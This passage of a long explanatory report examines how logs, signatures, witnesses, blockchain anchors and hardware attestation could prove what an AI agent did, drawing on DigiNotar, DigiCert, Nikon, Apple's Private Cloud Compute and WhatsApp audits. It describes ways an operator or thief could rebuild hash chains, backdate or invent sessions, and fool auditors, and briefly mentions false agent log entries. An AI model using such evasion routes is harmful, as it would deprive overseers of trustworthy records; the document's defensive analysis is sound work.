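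The logs were useful from then on. Fifteen minutes after declaring an incident, Cloudflare had used them to list nine of the certificates. It also searched them for unauthorised certificates for all its other names and found none.

A log therefore makes checking possible, but somebody still has to do it. The designers intended this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling state that logs do not detect false certificates and depend on domain owners to watch them. Crosby and Wallach go further and argue that if a log's operator knows nobody will audit an entry, the log gives no evidence of tampering, however good its hashes are.

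Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up domain names do not, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against them. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems.

The log cannot show what happened to the certificates after Fina issued them. Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare has no way to verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, although it would probably not have seen an interception close to the user.

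### Logs for records that outsiders cannot read

Certificates are public, so a stranger could find the ones for 1.1.1.1 and report them. A refund log contains customers' names and purchases, so the shop can publish only hashes of it. Outsiders can use those hashes to check a copy that the shop gives them later, but they can't search for suspicious refunds themselves.

AI records also have no equivalent of the browser that rejects unlogged certificates. If an agent issues a refund without logging it, the customer still receives the money. A payment processor could enforce logging by refusing to pay until it received a log's signed receipt for the refund.

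An anchor is a hash of a record, stored outside the operator's control. It can show that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the record was true.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group on this kind of log for supply chains, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). A supplier signs a statement about a product, for example that a piece of software passed a security test. A log registers the statement and returns a receipt containing a proof of inclusion. Anyone with the statement, the receipt and the log's public key can check the registration without contacting the supplier, but they cannot tell from the receipt whether the software passed the test.

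Proposals for applying such methods to AI agents were still Internet-Drafts in August 2026. These are working documents that anyone can submit, and many never become standards. One draft, IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), cites at least five others on signed or chained records, including one based on SCITT. It also acknowledges that chaining agents' records, signing them and verifying them offline are not new ideas. With so many overlapping proposals, an auditor can't yet expect one program to check the records of two vendors.

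Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, already publishes signatures in a public log, and developers can use it to sign a model's weight files. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists Sigstore among the systems that extend Certificate Transparency's approach, and notes that they all rely on a designated log or authority. Someone who downloads a signed model can check which account signed it, that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and that the signature is in the log. The developer can also watch the log for signatures that someone else made in its name, as a domain owner watches for certificates, but none of these checks shows the shop's auditor which model handled a refund.

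### What the witness in halo-record receives

Halo-record is a small open-source program by Brian Kuan that records an agent's actions in a hash chain. From time to time, the operator can send a witness the number of records so far and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* illustrates the purpose with an operator who deletes a Tuesday's embarrassing records and rebuilds the chain. The rebuilt chain no longer matches the values the witness received that night.

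A customer who has the log can make this comparison without a secret key or the vendor's permission. She needs all the witness's stored values, directly from the witness. The latest value alone would not be enough, because an operator who rebuilt the chain could also have sent the witness the new hash. The witness can't catch this when it happens, because it never receives the records and a plain hash chain has no short proof that each new hash extends the previous one.

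A stored count can reveal deleted records but not a refund that the harness never logged, so the project's PyPI page, *halo-record*, goes too far in claiming that an outside witness can prove completeness.

PyPI's page is clearer about who should run the witness. An operator that runs its own can satisfy itself that nobody has altered the log, but its customers need a witness they have reason to trust. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted witness. If the vendors under scrutiny pay for it, the service will have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the companies it audits.

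### Anchoring on a blockchain

The designers of *Agent Flight Recorder* wanted two companies in a dispute to be able to check a log without first agreeing on a witness. Their system divides events into groups, normally of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each group. It then combines the root of each tree, *M<sub>t</sub>*, with the value from the previous group:

*R<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*M<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

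where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The system writes *R<sub>t</sub>* to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The events stay with the operator, who encrypts each one under its own key.

In a dispute over one refund, the shop can give the auditor that event, its key and its inclusion proof. The auditor can then check the event against the blockchain without trusting the shop's servers or seeing other customers' refunds. Since everyone reads the same blockchain, the shop can't easily show the auditor one version of a log and its bank another. The designers tested this by splitting a log at ten different points. The anchored values revealed all ten splits, none of which was detectable from the log alone. That result was almost guaranteed, because a different history produces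 a different root.

The tests of simpler tampering are less demanding than they look. The hash chain alone detected nine out of ten edits, missing only a change to the last event, because no later event contains its hash. But an attacker who also rebuilt the chain, as in the refund example, would have avoided detection every time unless the events were already anchored.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each record took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Most of the events were synthetic. The cost of anchoring depends on which blockchain the operator uses and how often. The designers measured the computation used by 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, then estimated the cost for 100,000 events at assumed prices. The cheaper network in the table processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum.

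| Events per anchor | Longest unprotected period, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

An intruder who takes over the shop's server can rewrite any events that the system has not yet anchored, so the second column shows how much history is at risk. On the cheaper network, even the shortest period costs little. But many such networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage at that operator would leave more events unprotected. The shop could also deliberately delay its anchors, and no one would notice unless they were watching for gaps.

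The designers accept that a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides have already agreed to trust it. They did not test their system against either.

The blockchain also stores only hashes. If the shop loses or withholds the disputed event, the auditor can prove that the shop committed to some set of records at that time, but not what was in them. She has to know which blockchain entries belong to the shop, so the designers suggest that the operator publish the relevant account and address in a signed document. If the shop gave its auditor one account and its bank another, it could keep two correctly anchored logs, and neither the auditor nor the bank would notice until they compared the accounts they had been given.

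## When a signing key fails: DigiNotar, DigiCert and Nikon

The signed document that names the shop's blockchain account is trustworthy only if its signing key is secure, and the same is true of checkpoints, certificates and log entries. A thief who has the key can put any date on what they sign, so the theft casts doubt even on records signed before it. A certificate authority, a public log and a camera maker have each had to decide which of their old signatures people should still accept.

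### What DigiNotar's own logs could not settle

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the keys. The intruder who broke into its network in June 2011 did not need to extract them. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had taken over all eight servers that could request signatures from the module. Each key worked only while its smartcard was in the module, but some keys were always active because the servers used them for routine signing.

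DigiNotar's staff discovered the false certificates on July 19, nine days after the first forgery, when a routine test that had stopped working ran again. The test compared issued certificates with the company's back-office records, and some certificates had no matching record. The staff revoked the false certificates they could find and by the end of July believed the problem was over. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the company did not immediately tell its customers or the government. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning online. Chrome, which makes an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, had rejected one that carried DigiNotar's signature. DigiNotar's staff searched their management software for the certificate's serial number but did not find it.

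The logs could not show what else was missing, because they were on the servers that the intruder controlled. The software did sign its log files in blocks, and when a DigiNotar employee checked them, all but two files passed. One of the two failures matched a note that staff had shut down a server while it was issuing false certificates. But the files that passed included a gap of about eight hours on the server for government certificates, where somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched logging off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that although suspicious entries might hint at what the intruder had done, their absence proved nothing.

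The records also did not match, and nobody could establish how many false certificates existed. The logs listed 531 certificates with obviously false names, including Google, Skype and the CIA. The investigators recovered 332 of them from the databases and one more from the Gmail user's post, leaving 198 known only by name. The logs did not record serial numbers, which an authority needs to revoke a certificate. The databases, including deleted ones that the investigators recovered, also held 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

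Records kept elsewhere filled some of the gaps. The back-office files had exposed the first forgeries, and the Gmail user's copy supplied a serial number that was otherwise recorded only in a deleted database. DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. Its log contained queries from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, about the false Google certificate, and queries about four more of the unexplained serial numbers. DigiNotar kept this log too, but each entry came from an outside browser's query, so editing records on the issuing servers could not remove it. The log could not reveal a false certificate that no browser had checked.

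The dates on the certificates did not help to tell genuine ones from fraudulent ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out that the intruder had issued copies of genuine certificates with the same serial numbers and dates, changing only the public key. They could clear only the keys for electronic payments in shops, because the smartcard for those keys had reportedly stayed in a vault. An offline record of when staff used the other smartcards might have cleared more keys, but DigiNotar could not produce one.

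On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar stopped trying to list the bad certificates. Its status service began to return "revoked" for every serial number missing from the back-office records, instead of "good" or "unknown" as before. A fraudulent certificate that reused a genuine serial number would still have passed. Two days later, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted it did the same. The root was never replaced, and DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of the month.

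### A record dated five days before the theft

DigiNotar at first dated the revocation of the false certificates to the day it revoked them. It later backdated the revocation to the day of issue, so that the certificates would never count as valid. It could do this because it knew they were false, but a record that may be genuine is harder to deal with.

Suppose a thief copies the refund shop's signing key on day 10, and the shop discovers the theft on day 40. Someone then produces a signed approval for the $900 refund, dated day 5. The harness may have signed it on day 5, or the thief may have signed it on day 30 and typed in the earlier date. The signature is valid in both cases. The auditor can't reliably reject only what was signed after day 10, because the only date she has is one the thief could have chosen. She has to reject everything the key ever signed or risk accepting forgeries.

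A trusted timestamp gives her a second date. The shop sends a hash of each signed record to an outside time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together with its own key. This proves the signed record existed by then. An internet standard, RFC 3161, defines a common format for these timestamps.

| Outside timestamp on the approval | Date of the theft | Who could have signed it | Does the signature stand? |
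|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 10 | The harness or the thief | Not without other evidence |
| Day 5 | Day 10 | Only the harness | Yes |
| Day 25 | Day 10 | The harness, if the shop got the timestamp late, or the thief | Not without other evidence |
| Day 5 | Day 3, after further investigation | The harness or the thief | Not without other evidence |

The answer depends on the date of the theft, which is usually an estimate. DigiNotar's intruder had been in the network for about a month before anyone noticed. A safe cutoff is therefore the last moment for which there is good evidence that nobody else had the key. If the shop used day 40, the day it found out, it would accept 30 days of possible forgeries.

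A timestamp also shows only the latest date at which someone could have made the record. In May 2026, Canon launched a system for news organisations that adds timestamps from outside authorities to the origin data of photographs, but it warns that the time of capture comes from the camera's own clock and may not be accurate (Canon, 2026). The timestamp authority is also a new trust root, with a key that someone could steal.

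Unlike a timestamp on one record, a checkpoint that a witness received on day 6 would cover every entry up to then. It would therefore show whether an approval dated day 5 was genuine or had been inserted later.

### Chrome's cutoff for DigiCert's log

DigiCert, another certificate authority, had checkpoints to work with when an intruder broke into CT2, one of its public certificate logs, on the evening of May 2, 2020. The intruder used a recently disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, and DigiCert found out the next day. Rowley (2020), who announced the break-in for the company in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the intruder had probably not realised that the log's signing key was within reach, since they had made their presence obvious and were running other services on the machines. But DigiCert could not prove the key was safe, so Rowley advised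 everyone to assume the intruder had it.

A thief with that key could sign timestamps, which are promises to log certificates, with any date and never log the certificates. Rowley proposed distrusting everything after 5 p.m. on May 2, two hours before the break-in, because that was the time of the last checkpoint DigiCert knew to be good. Rowley gave the time in Mountain Standard Time, but DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gives it in Mountain Daylight Time, which differs by an hour. Stating a cutoff in UTC avoids this ambiguity.

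Chrome chose a later cutoff of 40 seconds past midnight UTC on May 4, when the log stopped accepting entries (O'Brien, 2020, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*). That was nearly a day after the break-in, and a member of the mailing list asked why Chrome would accept timestamps from the hours in between.

O'Brien replied that users' safety did not depend on the cutoff. Under Chrome's rules, a certificate with built-in timestamps needed at least two from logs that Chrome recognised when the authority issued it. At least one also had to come from a log that Chrome still recognised when it checked the certificate. From May 19, no CT2 timestamp could meet this second requirement, though those dated before the cutoff still counted towards the first. A thief who backdated a CT2 timestamp to April would therefore still need a timestamp from another log that Chrome recognised, and that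 log should make the certificate public.

Chrome thus never had to tell genuine timestamps from backdated ones. The cutoff set the date by which certificate authorities had to stop relying on CT2. According to O'Brien, cutoffs of May 2, May 4 and May 19 would all have protected users equally well, but the earliest would have broken certificates that complied with the rules when issued. Removing the log from Chrome would have broken millions of certificates. CT2 did not get a new key, and other logs, including newer ones run by DigiCert, replaced it.

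An agent's log could survive the theft of its signing key in the same way, but only if a second party had already been signing each record with a separate key.

Even a well-planned withdrawal has to reach everyone who checks signatures. In a comment under O'Brien's notice, a developer at the payments company Klarna reported that Google's servers were giving out versions of the log data that conflicted over CT2.

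### Valid signatures on false photographs

In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera attach content credentials to photographs, mainly for media organisations and others who need trustworthy images. Content credentials are signed data about an image's origin, in a format developed by the industry coalition C2PA. Users loaded a certificate onto their cameras, which then signed their photographs.

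Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several images into one. Horshack gave it an image from a second Z6III that had no certificate, and the first camera signed the result. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signatures were valid, and the camera had made them with its own key, which nobody had stolen.

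Nikon suspended the service and then told its users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* also reproduces the email. Genuine photographs lost their credentials too, because a checker could not tell their signatures from the one on the pug image. No cutoff date could have preserved those credentials, since the service had launched with the flaw. Outside timestamps would not have helped either, because the dispute was about what the camera had signed, not when.

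The revocation was also incomplete. A camera that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service kept its certificate and could go on signing. Programs for checking credentials could look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default, so they still accepted the pug image unless the lookup was switched on. Nikon could not fix this itself because other developers maintain the programs. No replacement seems to have appeared by May 2026, when DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* described Nikon as still working on such functions.

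The same can happen to an agent's log if a signing service signs whatever the harness sends it, including false entries like aider's. Protecting the key better does not prevent this.

### Keys that cannot sign last week's entries

If the danger is theft, the harness can limit the damage by changing its key often and destroying the old one each time. Bellare and Yee described this approach in 1997 and called the protection it gives "forward integrity". Schneier and Kelsey designed a logging system around the same idea. The harness starts with a secret key *k*<sub>1</sub> and computes each new key from the last:

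*k*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*(*k<sub>t</sub>*),

where *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse, such as a cryptographic hash. It seals the entries of day *t* with *k<sub>t</sub>*, computes the next day's key and deletes *k<sub>t</sub>*.

In a toy version, each new key is the last three digits of the previous key squared. A first key of 417 gives 173,889, so the second key is 889. Squaring 889 gives 790,321, so the third key is 321. Anyone who steals 889 can compute 321, but can recover 417 only by trying numbers until one fits. That takes moments with three digits, but a key of normal length has too many possible values to try.

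A thief who arrives on day 10 finds only *k*<sub>10</sub>. They cannot compute *k*<sub>5</sub>, so a forged approval dated day 5 fails the check, while a genuine one passes even without an outside timestamp. But the thief can compute *k*<sub>11</sub> and every key after it, so entries made after the theft are unprotected until the shop starts again with a new secret. Entries the harness made earlier on day 10 are also unprotected, because they used the same key. Changing keys every minute would protect more of those earlier entries, but none made after the theft.

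The harness must also destroy every copy of the old keys. If a backup of the server from day 5 still contains *k*<sub>5</sub>, a thief who finds the backup can forge that day's entries. In these early designs, a checker needs *k*<sub>1</sub> to recompute the later keys, but anyone who has *k*<sub>1</sub> can forge the entire log. Schneier and Kelsey therefore kept *k*<sub>1</sub> on a separate trusted machine. Later designs use signatures, so an auditor can check every period with one public key that cannot be used to forge entries.

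### A procedure to write before the theft

On day 40, the shop may have reasons to prefer one cutoff over another, for example if the disputed $900 refund falls between them. It should therefore commit to a procedure in advance. For the refund log, it could have five steps:

1. Detect misuse by regularly comparing the signed log with records from outside the signing system, such as the payment processor's list. Somebody must also check that the comparison is still running, since DigiNotar's had stopped.
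2. Revoke the key in a signed public notice. Checking programs should look for such notices by default and refuse to work from an outdated list.
3. Set the cutoff, in UTC, at the last outside checkpoint from a time when the key was demonstrably safe. If the shop sends one every night, that would be the checkpoint from day 9. Accept a signature as evidence only if a checkpoint or outside timestamp places it before the cutoff.
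4. Re-examine all the other records. A refund that also appears in the processor's list can stand on the processor's evidence, while an approval that nothing outside the shop confirms becomes "undecidable", in Zhao's term. Auditors then have to reopen any earlier conclusion that relied on it.
5. Replace the key, using an authority that the thief could not have reached.

If a signing key could appoint its own replacement, anyone who stole the key could appoint one too. The Update Framework, a design for protecting software updates, gives this power to separate root keys, which their holders can keep offline. A root file lists the keys for everyday tasks, and a set number of root holders, say three out of five, must sign any change to it. Replacing the root holders requires enough signatures from both the old group and the new one. The files also expire, so if an attacker blocks a new list,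 the checking program will reject the old one once it expires.

If each of five holders independently has a 1% chance of losing their key to a thief (an invented figure), the thief has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least three. The shop can also lose two of the keys and still replace its log's key. Like witnesses, the holders have to be separate parties, so the shop might give one key to its bank and another to its auditor.

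### What the Agent Audit Trail draft covers

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents, with a hash chain and optional signatures. It is a single-author Internet-Draft that no IETF working group has adopted. The August 19, 2026 version covers parts of the procedure above.

| Step | What the draft contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert within an hour if the chain of a high-risk system breaks, and a recommended comparison with a separately run copy of the log | A test for forged records that leave the chain intact |
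| Revocation | A code for refusing an action because the agent's identity has been revoked | A check for revoked keys when verifying old records |
| Cutoff | Optional outside timestamps, recommended at the higher of its five trust levels | A rule for using them after a theft |
| Re-examination | Nothing | The whole step |
| Replacement | A log event that records a change of key | A rule about who may authorise the new key, or a threshold of root holders |

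Sharif estimates that an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, compared with 1 or 2 milliseconds for a signature, and recommends requesting timestamps in batches. For a log of 10,000 records a day, requesting them one at a time would take between 8 and 33 minutes a day, which few organizations would find prohibitive.

The draft forbids backdating, but the checks that enforce this rule apply only within a session. Each session has its own chain, which starts from an empty value. A thief with the key could therefore invent an entire session on day 30, date it day 5, and give it consistent hashes, increasing timestamps and valid signatures. It would pass every check the draft requires for a session's chain. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate append-only system. If the shop had done this and the thief could not write to that system, an auditor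 could see that it held no hash from day 5 for the invented session.

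## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attested hardware and published software

A refund log can name the wrong model even if its signing key is sound and it has a full set of outside checkpoints. Attestation replaces that name with a chip's signed statement about the software it is running. Since 2024, Apple has used attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

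The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't stop them from keeping a copy. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, Apple promises that the servers use a request only to answer it, keep nothing afterwards and give nobody else access, not even Apple's staff. A user can't observe whether the servers do this, but her phone can check which software a server is running before sending it anything.

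### From a measurement to a decrypted request

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) names the parties to such a check. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to interact with the machine. An endorser vouches for the attester's hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements of approved software.

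In Apple's service, the check works like this:

1. When a server starts, its chip hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement, and any change to the software changes it. The server is the attester.
2. The chip signs the measurement together with a public key that phones can use to encrypt requests. The matching private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip.
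3. A certificate from Apple, the endorser, confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine server.
4. The user's phone, as verifier, checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the measurement in a public log of approved releases. Apple writes the log, so it is also the reference value provider.
5. If everything matches, the phone becomes the relying party and encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

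Suppose an approved release has the measurement 512, and somebody at Apple installs an altered version that saves every prompt. The altered version might have the measurement 077, which is not in the log, so phones would not use that server. The altered software can't report 512 instead, because the chip computes and signs the measurement. It also can't reuse the signed statement from a server running the approved release, because the signature also covers that server's encryption key.

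A measurement taken at start-up does not detect later changes, so Apple has to prevent those separately. The Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted code, which nobody can alter while the server runs, and administrators cannot log in remotely. But an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved software could still take control of a server without changing its measurement.

### What Apple publishes

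A software measurement is of little use to outsiders unless they can find out which software it represents. Apple therefore publishes the compiled software images and records the measurement of every production release in an append-only log, similar to the public certificate logs. Researchers can hash an image and compare the result with the log.

Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after logging the release, so phones may send data for up to three months to software that nobody outside Apple has inspected. The log entry still limits what Apple can publish later, because an image altered to hide something would have a different measurement from the one logged.

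Researchers can also run a release on their own Macs, in a research environment that Apple provides. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, this environment lets them modify and debug the software, send it requests and check that the log is consistent. Most of the software runs exactly as it does on the servers, but the boot process and the core of the operating system differ, and demonstration models produce the answers. Researchers can follow what the code does with a prompt, but they can't use this environment to test the model that customers get.

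Apple publishes only part of the source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, add that the builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't check the images against the source by rebuilding them. They can instead inspect the images, which contain the software the servers run, but this is much slower than reading source code.

The service leaves very little evidence for a later auditor. To protect privacy, Apple omitted general-purpose logging from the servers and lets only a fixed set of measurements and log messages leave them. Users can look up a record on their devices of which software the servers were running. A user who later suspected a leak could show which release received her request, but would have no record of what that release did with it.

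### Where the chain returns to Apple

The phone's check depends on at least six things that it does not test.

| What the check relies on | Who controls it | How an outsider might notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture of the server chips | Apple and its suppliers | Hardly at all, because outsiders don't have the servers |
| Certificates for the servers' keys | Apple | Through the outside observer and auditor who examine the process |
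| The program on the phone that performs the check | Apple | By taking the program apart |
| The log of approved releases | Apple | By comparing copies and checking that nothing has disappeared |
| Inspection of the published images | Researchers who choose to do it | By repeating the inspection |
| The relay that hides users' internet addresses | An outside company | With difficulty, if it secretly shared addresses with Apple |

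Apple makes the chip, certifies it, decides which software to approve and writes the program that checks all this. An iPhone owner who doesn't trust Apple at all gains little from the check.

Private Cloud Compute's design makes some kinds of cheating risky for Apple. Apple could add 077, the version that saves prompts, to the log, but the entry would stay there and researchers would expect to see the image. It could instead change the phones' software to accept unlisted servers, but anyone who took that software apart might find the change. Showing some phones a false log would work only until someone compared the log on one of those phones with the public copy. The risk would be lowest if Apple targeted only a few phones, because researchers would have to examine one of them to find the cheating.

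A false certificate would be much harder to notice. Someone who could issue Apple's server certificates could certify a key kept in ordinary software instead of a Secure Enclave. That software could sign the number 512 whatever code the server was running. Phones would accept the signature, and the log would contain nothing wrong.

The safeguards against this are mostly procedures. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution during manufacture, and an observer from outside the company monitors the checks before a server enters service. EY (2026), the accounting firm, audited this process for the year to April 30, 2026, and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. According to Apple's description in the same report, people from three separate Apple teams must be involved whenever it issues certificates. The signing devices are offline, each server has to pass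 five checks, and the teams confirm that the devices have not issued any certificates between sessions.

The audit makes a secret certificate less likely, since several people would have to conspire or make the same mistake, but all three teams work for the same employer. EY also did not test physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, and gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. Under EY's notice, only Apple, members of Apple's research device programme and Apple's enterprise customers may rely on the report, which excludes most people whose phones depend on the certificates.

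If a false server were admitted, it could not easily be used to target a particular user. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group cannot identify the user. The false server would receive a small share of requests, and its operator could not identify the senders as long as the relay company kept their IP addresses private.

### Google's data centres and Gemini technology

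Apple no longer makes all the hardware for Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* reported on June 8, 2026 that Apple was extending the service to Google Cloud. The new machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple also used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its own latest models. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved.

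Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If both must sign, an attacker with only one vendor's key can't forge the attestation. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. A second signature also doesn't help if genuine, correctly attested firmware has a flaw that exposes data.

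Google runs the data centres and also makes one of the security chips, Titan. Wherever Titan is one of the two roots, protection against Google depends on the other vendor. Apple does not say in the announcement which vendors vouch for which component.

In June, Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview period. EY's audit provides no assurance about these machines because the period it covers ended more than a month before the announcement.

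The service has also taken on longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published documents, has a 2026 copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide. The page lists agents that use tools over several turns and keep limited information between requests. It also describes "transitive trust", in which one server checks another server's attestation on behalf of the user's phone. The phone then relies on the first server's software to check the second properly, so a flaw in that software could affect more than one machine.

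### What the servers did with altered tokens

Dittmar and colleagues could check Apple's documentation themselves. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone, confirmed that it used the published protocol, and then tested the servers by sending them requests with altered tokens.

The tokens show that a device is allowed to use the service but do not reveal whose device it is. A phone obtains a long-lived token, then exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. Apple signs both kinds without seeing the values that would let it recognise them later. Dittmar and colleagues copied, reused and overwrote tokens on their own devices and recorded which requests the service still answered.

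| What Apple's name, documentation or source code implied | What happened |
|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
| The server checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived one | Tokens from two different Macs worked together |
| The server checks the signature on the long-lived token | The server accepted a token whose signature was all zeros |

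None of these faults broke the attestation or exposed another user's request. Someone with a false long-lived token would still have needed a valid one-time token to get an answer. The third result matters most for an auditor. The published source contains the signature check, but the servers evidently weren't applying it, so someone who had only read the source would have described the service wrongly.

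Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is not active. A setting may explain this, since Apple's guide describes settings that can change a server's behaviour while it is running, but nobody outside Apple has confirmed this. If a setting controls the check, the same measured code could run with the check on or off, and an auditor would need to know the settings as well as the measurement.

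They also found that each one-time token comes with a number that can link it to the long-lived token, and so link a user's requests together. Apple sends all the pieces needed to make this link only to the server that handles the request, so users depend on that server to discard them. After receiving the reports, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Dittmar and colleagues found that earlier requests had no effect on later answers, which they regard as support for Apple's privacy claims. This support is weaker than it looks, because the result would be the same whether the servers deleted each request or saved it and never used it in an answer. Evidence of deletion has to come from the software images and the attestation.

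The check also begins only after the phone's software has selected a request to send to the servers. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device switches between its own model and the servers without notifying the user, and has no setting that keeps all processing local. Summarising an email, for example, sends it to a server.

### Approved software can still give bad answers

Attestation supports the claim that approved software ran. Whether the software or the model behaved well is a separate claim. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* separates identity attestation from semantic attestation, which would concern what the software means or does. If *B* is the server's software, *m*(*B*) its measurement and *L* the log, then the phone's comparison asks only whether

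*m*(*B*) ∈ *L*.

Nothing in this test refers to what *B* does with a prompt.

Dittmar and colleagues also tested the model, and their results suggest that approved software can still give poor answers. The model tended to agree with statements in a personality questionnaire, even when two of them contradicted each other. When forced to choose between job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, it always picked the first one, whatever race the name suggested. Some difficult exam questions sent it into a loop, and users would typically have waited about 22 seconds without getting an answer. These results should all have come from approved software, because the requests went through the on-device program that checks a server's attestation.

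If the shop's agent ran on attested servers, the refund auditor could find out in the same way which software handled the $900 refund, but not whether the agent should have paid it.

To connect the two claims, someone has to test a particular system and then show that the attestation covers the same code, model weights, instructions and settings. Leaving out the weights would be a serious gap. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early critique by a security firm, describes an attack that swaps a model's weights as the program loads them. Apple says its model files have the same integrity protection as its code, which should prevent a simple swap like this.

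Repeated testing from outside can also help show whether the model has changed. Dittmar and colleagues ran their main tests between December 2025 and early March 2026, and when they repeated some questions, the answers stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than an exact measurement, because a small change might not affect the answers to those questions, but it doesn't rely on Apple's certificates.

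### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's WhatsApp has a similar service, Private Processing, for tasks such as summarising messages. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips meant to hide data even from Meta, which operates the servers. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Meta commissioned two outside audits, which reported 21 and 28 problems.

The longer list comes from Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which rates eight of its 28 findings as high severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) adds that these eight could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

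One of the eight was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness, so a phone could not tell a new statement from an old one. An attacker who had stolen a server's encryption key could keep presenting the matching statement, even after Meta had repaired the server. The usual remedy is for the phone to send a random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all the problems before release. If Meta had launched without the audits, attestation could have correctly confirmed that the approved software was running, even though that software contained flaws.

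The other auditor, NCC Group (2025), mainly reviewed source code. Its review included the public proofs for both the server software and the instructions given to the model. Including the instructions in the evidence is useful because changing them can change a model's answers even if the program and weights stay the same.

Both audits describe the service as it was at the time. Meta revised *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), its technical paper on the design, in March and October 2026, and an audit from 2025 doesn't cover anything Meta has added since. Users also have to trust Meta's app to carry out the check, much as iPhone owners have to trust Apple's software.

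Meta's design differs from Apple's original mainly in that Meta does not make the chips. Meta can't issue a false AMD certificate on its own, so the chain of evidence ends with AMD and NVIDIA rather than with the company that runs the service. It also rests on the assumption that nobody can extract a signing key from a chip, including Meta, which has the machines in its own data centres.

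## Attestation keys taken from the chip, and the TRACE standard for agent records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a standard format for records of what an AI agent did, signed by software running inside attested hardware. Like WhatsApp's Private Processing, it depends on nobody being able to extract a signing key from a chip. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, sells confidential computing, a way of running software so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or change it. AMD and Intel, which make chips that TRACE relies on, helped write the standard. Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, also took part.

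The format appeared in June 2026. On August 25, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance. It named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

### What one record contains

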